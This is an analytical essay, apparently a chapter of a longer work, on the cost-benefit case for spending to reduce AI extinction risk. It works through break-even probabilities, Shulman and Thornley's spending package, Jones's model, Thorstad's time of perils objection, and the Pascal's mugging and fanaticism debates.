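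People can't buy a percentage point of safety directly. They can pay for a measure that might reduce the risk, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how well it works. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, r the share of that risk the measure removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost. The expected benefit is p × r × L, so the measure is worth its cost when

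p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. For the United States, L is 340 million lives at $10 million each, or $3,400 trillion. A measure that costs $100 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk breaks even at

$100 billion / (0.01 × $3,400 trillion) ≈ 0.29%.

| Cost of the measure | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
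| $10 billion | 1% | 0.03% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 0.29% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| $10 trillion | 10% | 2.9% |
| $10 trillion | 1% | 29% |

On the 2022 tournament's median forecasts of extinction by 2100 (0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts), both groups should support the measure in the second row. The superforecasters should reject the ones in the third and fourth, which the experts should just about accept. Nobody with either estimate should support the last. (Discounting deaths that lie decades away, as governments do, would raise all the thresholds.)

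The share of the risk that a measure removes is as hard to estimate as p(doom), and it can be negative. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of removing 5% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding the same amount, perhaps by driving research to less careful countries. On average it removes 1% of the risk, so it has the same break-even probability as a measure that certainly removes 1%. If the two chances were equal, the law would remove nothing on average, and no p(doom) would be high enough to justify its cost.

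### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley use this kind of calculation to argue that the US government spends far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

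With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value these at $7 million each, the bottom of the government's range, which gives $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7% a year. That still leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. With less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

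The estimated cut of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, differing in whatever we are uncertain about, and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, but on their figures the chance of such a catastrophe in the next decade is about 1.85%, so the package would have to remove more than a twentieth of it. Under their cautious assumptions, the break-even cut is about 0.06 points, which doesn't leave much room for error.

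Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they list, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, although AI makes up over half of the risk in the estimates they use, which come from the philosopher Toby Ord. The case for the pandemic measures is also firmer, because it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

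AI has no such record, but the AI measures cost so little that even a very small cut in risk would justify them. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000. That is less than a six-hundredth of the AI risk that Ord's estimates imply for the decade. Even someone who thinks Ord's figure is ten times too high could consider the money well spent.

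More expensive measures may require countries to cooperate. Shulman and Thornley note that, on the cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Chevalier is less hopeful, because every country benefits whether or not it pays. For example, Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing.

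### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package is worth its cost, while Jones asks how much a society should spend if it can choose any amount. In his model, a typical person spends ten years dividing their income between consumption and reducing AI risk. AI then either kills everyone or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, people live out the rest of their lives. Each additional dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before.

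Jones starts with a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The risk that remains is therefore

0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ⁿ,

where n is the total spending, measured in years of GDP. He values an average American's remaining life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. (An earlier model of his weighed AI's benefits against extinction. This one takes it for granted that people will build AI.)

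In the model, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% a year if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges, such as a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

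These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting value of $100,000 per percentage point of risk removed. Spending 1.58 years of GDP costs about $134,000 per person, but the third of a percentage point it removes is worth only about $33,000. The discrepancy seems to come from the model's units. Its equation counts the benefit of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one. If it counted the cost of all ten, the same assumptions would justify no spending, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction. Spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.4%, and the optimal amount would be 15.8% of GDP at a risk of 10%.

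So the model can still support enormous spending, but only for people about as worried as Hubinger. Jones's broader claim, that a 1% risk is enough to justify it, holds only if spending reduces the risk more effectively than he assumes. Shulman and Thornley's AI measures might do that, since the first few billion dollars in a neglected field could achieve far more per dollar than Jones's formula allows.

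*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which even a low probability of extinction justifies massive spending and people would sometimes prefer not to develop the technology at all. Jones assumes that safety spending and AI development are separate choices. Lashkari doubts this, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI. If a measure delays useful products, its cost includes the benefits that people have to wait for.

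### Counting people who don't exist yet

In one variation, Jones adds a single future generation as large as the present one. This triples the value of survival and raises recommended spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Longtermists, who put great weight on how the distant future goes, would add far more people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could exist. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, each star might power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. That would be enough for 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ in all. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind counts as a person, Bostrom also gave an estimate of 10²³, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star.

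Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants to maximize total wellbeing should simply minimize existential risk, rather than develop technology as fast as possible, although every century of delay loses 10²³ lives even on the lower estimate. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction loses everything. If the future could last a billion years, one percentage point of it is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

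This reasoning gives enormous value to minute changes in probability. Suppose an action lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Counting just one century of Bostrom's biological humans, its expected value is

10⁻¹² × 10²³ = 10¹¹ lives,

or 100 billion. By this count it is better than certainly saving all 8.3 billion people alive today. Whether anyone should accept such a trade is the problem of fanaticism, but the calculation can also go wrong before that question comes up.

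The argument depends on at least two moral assumptions: that creating a happy person is good in the way that saving one is, and that distance in time makes little or no difference to how much a life counts. At a steady discount rate of 3% a year, one of the rates that US agencies use, a life 10,000 years from now would count for about 10⁻¹²⁸ of a life today, and Bostrom's galaxies of people would be worth almost nothing. Agencies discount future benefits because people prefer to have them sooner and because money can earn a return in the meantime. Many philosophers think neither is a reason to care less about a future person's suffering.

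### Risks that come later

Thorstad disputes some of Carlsmith's premises, but he also has an objection that applies even if future people matter as much as people alive today. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the more dangerous we think the world is, the less we should value reducing the danger, because people saved from one catastrophe may be killed by the next.

Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and that each century it survives has the value v. If it gets through this one, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

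v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v / r.

At a risk of 10% a century, this is worth ten centuries. A measure that lowers only the present century's risk by d is therefore worth d × v / r. The table shows the value of a cut of 0.1 percentage points, assuming ten billion people live in each century.

| Risk in every century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Lives gained by a cut of 0.1 points |
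|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 50 million |
| 10% | 10 | 100 million |
| 1% | 100 | 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 billion |

The same cut is worth 200 times as much in the safest of these worlds as in the most dangerous. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth exactly v, the value of a single century, whatever the risk is. At a 10% risk, Gowers's cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 100 million lives, which is substantially more than his figure of eight million but far below Bostrom's numbers.

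The example assumes a constant population, and growth would raise the totals. But growth couldn't easily justify Bostrom's figures. Even light takes tens of millions of years to cross the Virgo Supercluster, and at a risk of 10% a century, the chance that humanity survives for even one million years is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸.

Longtermists can combine a high risk today with an enormous future only if they accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 0.001% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it will then last about 100,000 more centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth a trillion lives, 10,000 times as many as if the risk stayed at 10%. Thorstad thinks the evidence for the hypothesis is poor. If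 he is right, reducing existential risk may still be valuable, but not overwhelmingly so.

### Is a small chance of a safe future enough?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely. If someone gives it a 1% chance and thinks that the risk otherwise stays at 10% a century, the cut of 0.1 points is worth

0.01 × 1 trillion + 0.99 × 100 million ≈ 10.1 billion lives.

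The scenario assigned a 99% probability contributes only 1% of the total expected value. To defeat the longtermist argument, a critic therefore has to show that the probability of the time of perils hypothesis is negligible, not just that the hypothesis is probably false.

Something similar happens without any sudden drop in risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, compares estimates of a constant yearly risk by the economists Nicholas Stern and Yew-Kwang Ng. Ng's is at least ten times lower. If Stern's is 0.1% a year and Ng's is 0.01%, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years on Stern's estimate and 10,000 on Ng's. Someone who finds them equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the lifespan that a constant risk of about 0.018% a year would give. That risk is much closer to Ng's estimate than to Stern's because the longer lifespan contributes most of the average.

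Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, answers that a probability of 1% needs an argument too. He makes up a rival hypothesis, the "time of carols", in which all future people spend their lives bound and listening to endless Christmas carols. That would be terrible on an enormous scale, but he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless equally strong claims about the distant future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another.

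Large versions of the time of perils hypothesis also claim that the risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and that it will then stay low without exception for a million years or more. If each of these four claims had a one in ten chance given the earlier ones, the whole hypothesis would have a probability of 1 in 10,000. At that probability, it adds no more to the total in the example above than a constant 10% risk does. But multiplying four cautious guesses can also make a reasonable hypothesis look absurd, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy.

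Thorstad adds that longtermists can't use this reply every time somebody raises a doubt. Suppose an action looks a million times better than the alternatives, but only if the risk falls, the future population is huge and a controversial moral theory is true. If each condition has a 1% chance given the ones before it, the advantage disappears, because 0.01³ is one in a million.

Chappell objected in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, that the 1% was only an illustration for people who found it reasonable, and that the carols are not remotely as credible as a time of perils. He has a good case on the logic, since calling a hypothesis probably false is a much weaker claim than calling its probability negligible. But Thorstad is right that the probability can't be derived from the logic. The carols comparison is unfair in one respect,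 because people want to avoid extinction and will work towards a lasting fall in risk, whereas nobody is working towards endless carols. This is a reason to give the time of perils a probability far above 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but it doesn't settle whether the right figure is 1% or 1 in 100,000.

### What the interests of present people can justify

Many decisions don't depend on this dispute. If Shulman and Thornley's package works as well as they expect, it is worth its cost for Americans alive today. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a $10 trillion measure that removes a tenth of it is also worth its cost for Americans alive today, since the measure breaks even at a risk of 2.9%.

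The case for reducing the risk depends on the far future only when the reduction is tiny or the cost extreme. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth about $3,400 to all living Americans combined, but by Bostrom's count of future lives it is worth more than saving everyone on Earth. A government that accepted his count might build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them. Shulman and Thornley think voters would quickly remove such a government. They argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that governments should spend only as much on refuges and similar projects as people now alive are willing to pay.

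A long delay to AI is harder to judge if only the interests of present people count. Bostrom argues that a utilitarian would wait for centuries if that made success more likely. But he also considers someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. That person has a reason to want advanced technology soon, because it might cure diseases or slow ageing in time to help those people, and has to weigh the lives lost while waiting against the lives at risk from going ahead.

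## Tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

By Bostrom's count of future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion has more expected value than saving everyone alive today for certain. Critics who compare work on AI risk to buying a lottery ticket object to giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of a much larger one. The sacrifice will almost certainly achieve nothing, but someone who maximizes expected value makes it anyway because the possible benefit is so large. Philosophers have looked for a principled way to refuse such trades, and every way they have found has serious drawbacks.

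### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless paid five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, in which 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and the stranger's number is vastly larger still.

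The stranger is almost certainly lying, but suppose the victim gives the threat a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of being real. The expected number of deaths from refusing is the threatened number divided by 10¹⁰⁰, which is still enormous, so a victim who goes by expected value pays. To avoid paying, they would have to put the chance at exactly zero or lower it as fast as the threatened number grows.

Yudkowsky couldn't see how to justify the second option. In formal versions of Occam's razor, each extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis roughly halves its probability. Adding an arrow to the threat takes only a few digits. That might make the threat a hundred times less likely, but it multiplies the number of victims by far more. One could instead penalise hypotheses for the size of the world they describe. Yudkowsky asks whether we should then believe that the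 galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less space to compute. He thinks that paying is a mistake, but he admits at the end of *Pascal's Mugging* that he has no satisfactory solution.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal puts the chance that a mugger has magic powers and will keep a promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return for his wallet. The expected gain is

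10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days,

which is worth more to Pascal than the wallet, so he hands it over. The mugger wins by choosing the prize after hearing the probability. Pascal's original wager was about an infinite reward, but Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", so banning infinities from the calculation wouldn't help. Ordinary risk aversion wouldn't help either. If Pascal's utility were the square root of his happy days, the mugger would only have to square the number on offer.

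### Fifty thousand reasonable trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) arrives at a gamble as hopeless as the mugger's through steps that each look sensible, so the silliness of the mugger's story is not a good reason to dismiss the problem. A dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 99.9%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so after n trades the person has a ticket for 10ⁿ years that works with probability 0.999ⁿ.

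| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, and few people would turn down the first one. But someone who accepts all 50,000 has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

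There are only three possible responses. One is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The person can then say that every trade was an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first. But if they act on this, they would pay a little for each trade, pay again to swap the last ticket for the first, and then be willing to repeat the whole series.

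They can also accept the last ticket. On this view, however good a sure thing is, even a tiny chance of a prize is better if the prize is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and most other philosophers call it fanaticism.

The remaining response, which they call timidity, is to stop trading at some point. A person who stops after 700 trades has a 49.64% chance of 10⁷⁰⁰ years, and must hold that no prize, however large, would justify lowering that chance to 49.59%.

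Timidity is much harder to defend when the prize is other people's lives than when it is a longer life for oneself. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, and a timid person would not accept a 9.9% chance instead, however many lives it could save. Now suppose a win instead saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. This is clearly better. We can keep improving the raffle in this way, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 improvements in total, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody, which is a gamble the timid person refuses.

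Timid people also have to let events they can't influence affect their choices. Suppose option A has a 10.01% chance of saving 1,000 people, option B has a 10% chance of saving just over a billion, and a timid person prefers A. They learn that 1,000 of these people live in a distant galaxy, where somebody else has a 10% chance of saving them whatever the timid person does. The choice is therefore between a 0.01% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 10% chance of saving a billion. Described like this, B is obviously better, although the overall probabilities and numbers of people saved haven't changed.

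### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks we should choose a tiny chance of an enormous good over a certain but modest one. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The alternative is research into running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, which has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson's own intuition favours the bednets, but he doesn't trust it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. In another study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

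His strongest arguments concern ancient history. Our choices today can't change how well people lived in ancient Egypt, so their lives shouldn't affect which charity is better. But if there is a limit to how good the world can be, happier lives in ancient Egypt put the world closer to that limit, and a life saved today adds less. The donor would therefore need to know how well ancient Egyptians lived before choosing a charity.

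An opponent of fanaticism can avoid this by insisting that known facts about the past never change the ranking of two options. Wilkinson replies that this view runs into trouble when the past is uncertain. Suppose the safe option saves one life for certain, the risky one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving an enormous number, and the opponent considers the safe one at least as good. For any target set for the total value of world history, the safe option can raise the total to the target only if the rest of history falls short by one life or less, while the risky option can do so even if it falls short by much more.

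If we are very unsure about the past, the chance that history falls short by one life or less might be only 0.01%, and the chance that it falls short at all might be 50%. The safe option then raises the chance of reaching the target by 0.01 percentage points. The risky one raises it by a thousandth of 50%, which is 0.05 points. With the right kind of uncertainty, the risky option gives a better chance of reaching every target, and hardly anyone denies that such an option is better. (Philosophers call this principle stochastic dominance.)

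So the opponent has to prefer the risky option just because they don't know enough about the past. Wilkinson then imagines that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and that years of research would remove it. The opponent knows in advance that they would no longer prefer the risky option, whatever they discovered, yet they must prefer it until they have done the research. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

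### Why the arguments are not conclusive

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) objects that the principles behind these arguments also conflict with fanaticism or with each other. The argument about the distant galaxy assumes we can ignore whatever is the same under both options. Russell tests this assumption with lottery W, a version of the St Petersburg game that creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but each prize is one life smaller, so W is better than either.

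If we can ignore distant events, then W here and an identical W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But Russell links the lotteries to the same coin tosses so that X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as the two Ws. So if only the number of happy lives matters, the principle that we can ignore distant events can't be true in general. A version restricted to lotteries with finitely many prizes would still support fanaticism. Russell leaves open whether there is any reason to believe the restricted version that isn't also a reason to believe the general one.

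Fanatics also face the problem that Wilkinson finds in their opponents' views. Fanaticism implies that some gambles are better than every one of their possible outcomes. Someone who takes such a gamble knows in advance that, whatever the outcome, they would rather exchange it for a new gamble of the same kind. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks that every consistent view in this area is very strange.

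Beckstead and Thomas show that dividing our credence between fanaticism and its rivals can't produce a compromise if we handle moral uncertainty by expected utility too. A weighted sum of several theories' utilities has no upper limit if just one of them has none, so a person who gives fanaticism even a 1% credence will act like a fanatic when the prize is large enough. They suggest that this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty some other way.

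### Ignoring small chances or capping the stakes

The philosopher Bradley Monton would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. People often defend maximizing expected value on the grounds that it works out in the long run. Monton replies that we live only once, and that nobody lives long enough for a one-in-a-quadrillion bet to succeed. Wilkinson answers that many people's choices together determine how well the world goes, so unlikely bets could succeed when many people make them. That is plausible for one-in-a-million chances. At one in 10¹⁰⁰, success would require vastly more decision-makers than humanity is ever likely to include, though Wilkinson thinks the universe may contain infinitely many.

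A threshold also makes decisions depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes of a gamble, except to break ties. Suppose we ignore the best and worst outcomes up to a probability of 1 in 100,000. A chance of saving 10⁸⁰ people that is very slightly below the threshold is then no better than a chance of saving one person that is very slightly above it. We would also still give a mugger everything we own if he promised enough in return and we thought there was a 1.1 in 100,000 chance that he was telling the truth.

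The other main way to avoid the problem is to limit how good any outcome can be. If no outcome can be worth more than saving 100 trillion lives, a one in 10¹⁵ chance of anything is worth at most a tenth of a life, and nobody needs to pay the mugger much. This is a form of timidity, so the arguments about the raffle and the distant galaxy apply to it. It also leads to extreme caution near the limit. Suppose 10 billion happy years are almost as good as anything can be. One coin flip gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, but an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone with this limit has to prefer the first flip to avoid the risk of an extra second of misery.

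A limit on value doesn't rule out all long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was wonderful too. If they are right, the world is so close to the limit that helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. A policy that helps a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true, could therefore be better than one that helps everyone alive if the historians are right. Capping harms is even harder to accept, because once enough people are suffering, the suffering of another billion would hardly count.

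The limit's effect on arguments about AI catastrophe depends on how high it is. A limit of 100 trillion lives would rule out arguments that depend on Bostrom's 10²³ or 10³⁸ future people, but it would hardly change the value of saving the 8.3 billion people alive now.

### Doctorow's charge

In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, published on his blog Pluralistic in April 2026, the writer Cory Doctorow accused people who worry about AI of making Pascal's wager. He had just shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who leads LawZero, a project to develop safe and open AI as a public good. According to Doctorow, Bengio said several times that the possibility of AI doing terrible harm made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions.

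In his own objection to the wager, Doctorow asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, the world has already spent over $1.4 trillion trying to create superhuman AI. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wants another $2 trillion to $3 trillion, and Elon Musk has proposed surrounding the sun with solar collectors to power the AI. If all of this failed, believers could still say that they needed more, even a second sun.

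This is a good objection to people who keep spending money to build superintelligence, but Bengio was arguing for precautions. One could make a similar objection to precautions, since no number of safe years would prove the danger was never real. But that is also true of most rare dangers, including large asteroids.

The comparison with Pascal doesn't fit Bengio well either. Doctorow himself describes him as "very certain" that AI is about to become superhuman and do horrible things unless people get it under control, so Bengio isn't relying on a tiny chance of disaster. The two men disagree about the probability, because Doctorow doesn't think current techniques will lead to intelligence at all. Doctorow does offer Bengio a bargain in which they would first build open, auditable technology to protect people from today's corporations, and he would then help turn it against a dangerous AI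 if one appeared. A sceptic can accept this precaution without betting on a remote possibility, because the technology would be useful even if no dangerous AI appeared.

### How much one person can change

Most people who defend work on AI risk reply that the danger isn't remote. Estimates of 1% to 10% are common, and even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, has urged people who work on existential risk not to argue from low probabilities at all. He thinks some projects have at least a moderate chance of success and should get the money first.

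Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, answers that this reply uses the wrong probability. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly has no influence over the coin. The relevant probability is the chance that your own action changes the outcome. This is also why Gowers's calculation depended much more on the size of the risk reduction than on p(doom).

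Thornley nevertheless thinks that an individual's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is high enough to matter, because his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and heads of AI companies. That is weak evidence of influence, since hundreds of millions of people may be equally close to a president and most of them have no effect on policy.

A better way to estimate one person's influence is to divide the effect of the whole effort among its contributors. Suppose 10,000 researchers together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The average researcher lowers it by one in a million, which is worth 8,300 lives if we count only people now alive. Or suppose a $10 billion programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. A donor who gives $1,000 contributes a ten-millionth of the money and lowers the risk by one in 10 billion, worth about 0.83 lives.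 Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that $3,710 spent on bednets prevents one child's death, so $1,000 would save about 0.27 lives. On these invented figures for AI, the donor does about three times as much good by giving to the programme as by giving to bednets. If the programme lowers the risk by only 0.01 points, bednets do about three times as much good.

Whether the charge applies also depends on who is choosing. In the comments on Thornley's post, a reader argued that people usually debate what society or the US government should do, not one person. Thornley agreed that a high p(doom) is a good answer to the charge in that case, because a government plausibly has a substantial chance of preventing the disaster.

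Another reader pointed out that tiny contributions can add up to a large one. If each of the 10,000 researchers ignored chances below 1 in 100,000, none of them would do the work, and the world would lose the whole percentage point. This is a strong objection to applying Monton's threshold to one person at a time.

### Voting, seatbelts and the far future

Voting is the standard example of a small chance that people rightly take seriously. Suppose that one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and that the better candidate would be worth $500 to each of 100 million citizens. The vote is then worth $5,000 to the country in expectation, which easily justifies spending an hour to cast it. Seatbelts are similar. If each drive has a 1 in 10 million chance of a crash in which the belt saves the driver's life, the belt will almost certainly make no difference today,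 but over 50,000 drives the chances add up to about 1 in 200.

We know that votes decide elections and that seat belts save lives. The chance that one vote or one use of a belt will matter is small because these effects are spread over many people or many occasions. With Pascal's mugger, by contrast, the chance of a payoff is small only because the whole story is probably false. If a million people each paid the mugger, they would almost certainly all get nothing, because they would all have fallen for the same lie.

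Work on AI risk is a mixture of the two. If the field as a whole lowers the risk by a percentage point, an average researcher's one-in-a-million share is like a vote. If there is only a 1% chance that the field achieves anything, the expected share falls to one in 100 million, which is still worth 83 lives. But adding more researchers won't make their shared assumptions more likely to be correct. The comparison with voting therefore still holds when there is some doubt about whether safety research works, but it is much weaker if the entire case depends on a theory that is almost certainly wrong.

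It fails when the total is large only if we count future generations. The table compares the expected number of lives saved when we count people now alive with the number when we count Bostrom's 10²³ biological humans for a single century.

| Chance that one person's work prevents extinction | Lives, counting people now alive | Lives, counting 10²³ future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | 10¹⁷ |
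| 1 in 10 billion | 0.83 | 10¹³ |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.000008 | 100 million |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | less than one ten-billionth | 1,000 |

In the first two rows, someone who cares only about people now alive may have good reason to act, just as a voter does. In the last two, they have practically none, and the case for acting depends on the size of the future. A voter doesn't rely on enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability in this way. If the chance of deciding the election fell from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10¹⁵, the vote would be worth less than a hundredth of a cent, and the voter could stay at home.

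In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour extends this problem to everyday actions. His mugger claims no magic powers and asks only for a pint. The argument relies on plausible claims about the long-term future and a realistic, though minute, chance that such an action affects it. If the future might contain 10²³ people or more, even buying a stranger a drink could have a higher expected value than saving a life.

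### Rival remote hazards

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes another well-known flaw in the wager, which is that many religions promise eternal bliss to believers and eternal punishment to everyone else. A person who follows one of them for a tiny chance of heaven has to explain why they didn't choose another. Similarly, a person who focuses on one remote hazard because it has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe has to explain why they didn't choose a different hazard.

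In 2000, the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the safety case for particle collider experiments that might, on one speculative theory, create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Kent (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that many colleagues resisted the elementary point that a risk's impact matters as well as its probability. If we know only that the probability of destroying the Earth is below 2 in 100,000, the expected loss could still be as high as 100,000 lives. If future people are counted, Kent's rough upper limit on the expected loss is 10¹³ lives.

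Before anyone acts on a tiny probability of an enormous impact, he wants credible bounds on both, and a "horizon scan" of other hypotheses for which probability times impact is as large or larger. He doesn't conclude that physicists should act on every such estimate.

Kent then offers his own candidate. Physics beyond quantum theory might make far more powerful computers possible, and he would much prefer humans to discover it while they can still steer AI, rather than leave the discovery to AI systems that design themselves. He gives 1% credence to one version, in which a new kind of measurement revolutionises AI in the medium term. He argues that even credences a thousand times lower would justify supporting the research, unless Pascal's mugging turns out to require a very large discount.

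To see why the horizon scan matters, suppose the lower credence, 1 in 100,000, is right. Suppose also that making the discovery first would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000, and that a research programme has a 1 in 100 chance of making that happen (both figures are invented). The programme then lowers the risk by one in 10 billion, which is worth 0.83 lives today, or 10¹³ if we count 10²³ future people. The $10 billion AI programme above lowers the risk by one in 1,000, which makes it 10 million times better. Counting future people doesn't change that ratio, because it multiplies the value of both programmes by the same amount. The choice between two ways of preventing extinction therefore depends on the probabilities and the costs, not on the size of the future, and the probabilities are hardest to estimate when they are tiny.

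The most awkward rival arguments recommend the opposite action. Speyer observes in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* that the same logic supports long-shot bets on utopia. If a tiny chance that AI destroys an enormous future is a reason to stop building it, a tiny chance that only AI can secure such a future is a reason to build it faster. Someone who accepts only the first argument needs evidence that the first chance is larger.

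Individual safety projects have this problem too, because they can backfire. A technique that makes AI systems more reliable may also make them more profitable and speed up their development. Suppose a researcher's work has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing it. The work then lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10 million, which saves 830 of the people alive today in expectation. If the chance of causing extinction is instead 1.1 in a million, the same work kills 830 people in expectation, and nobody can estimate such chances to within 10%.

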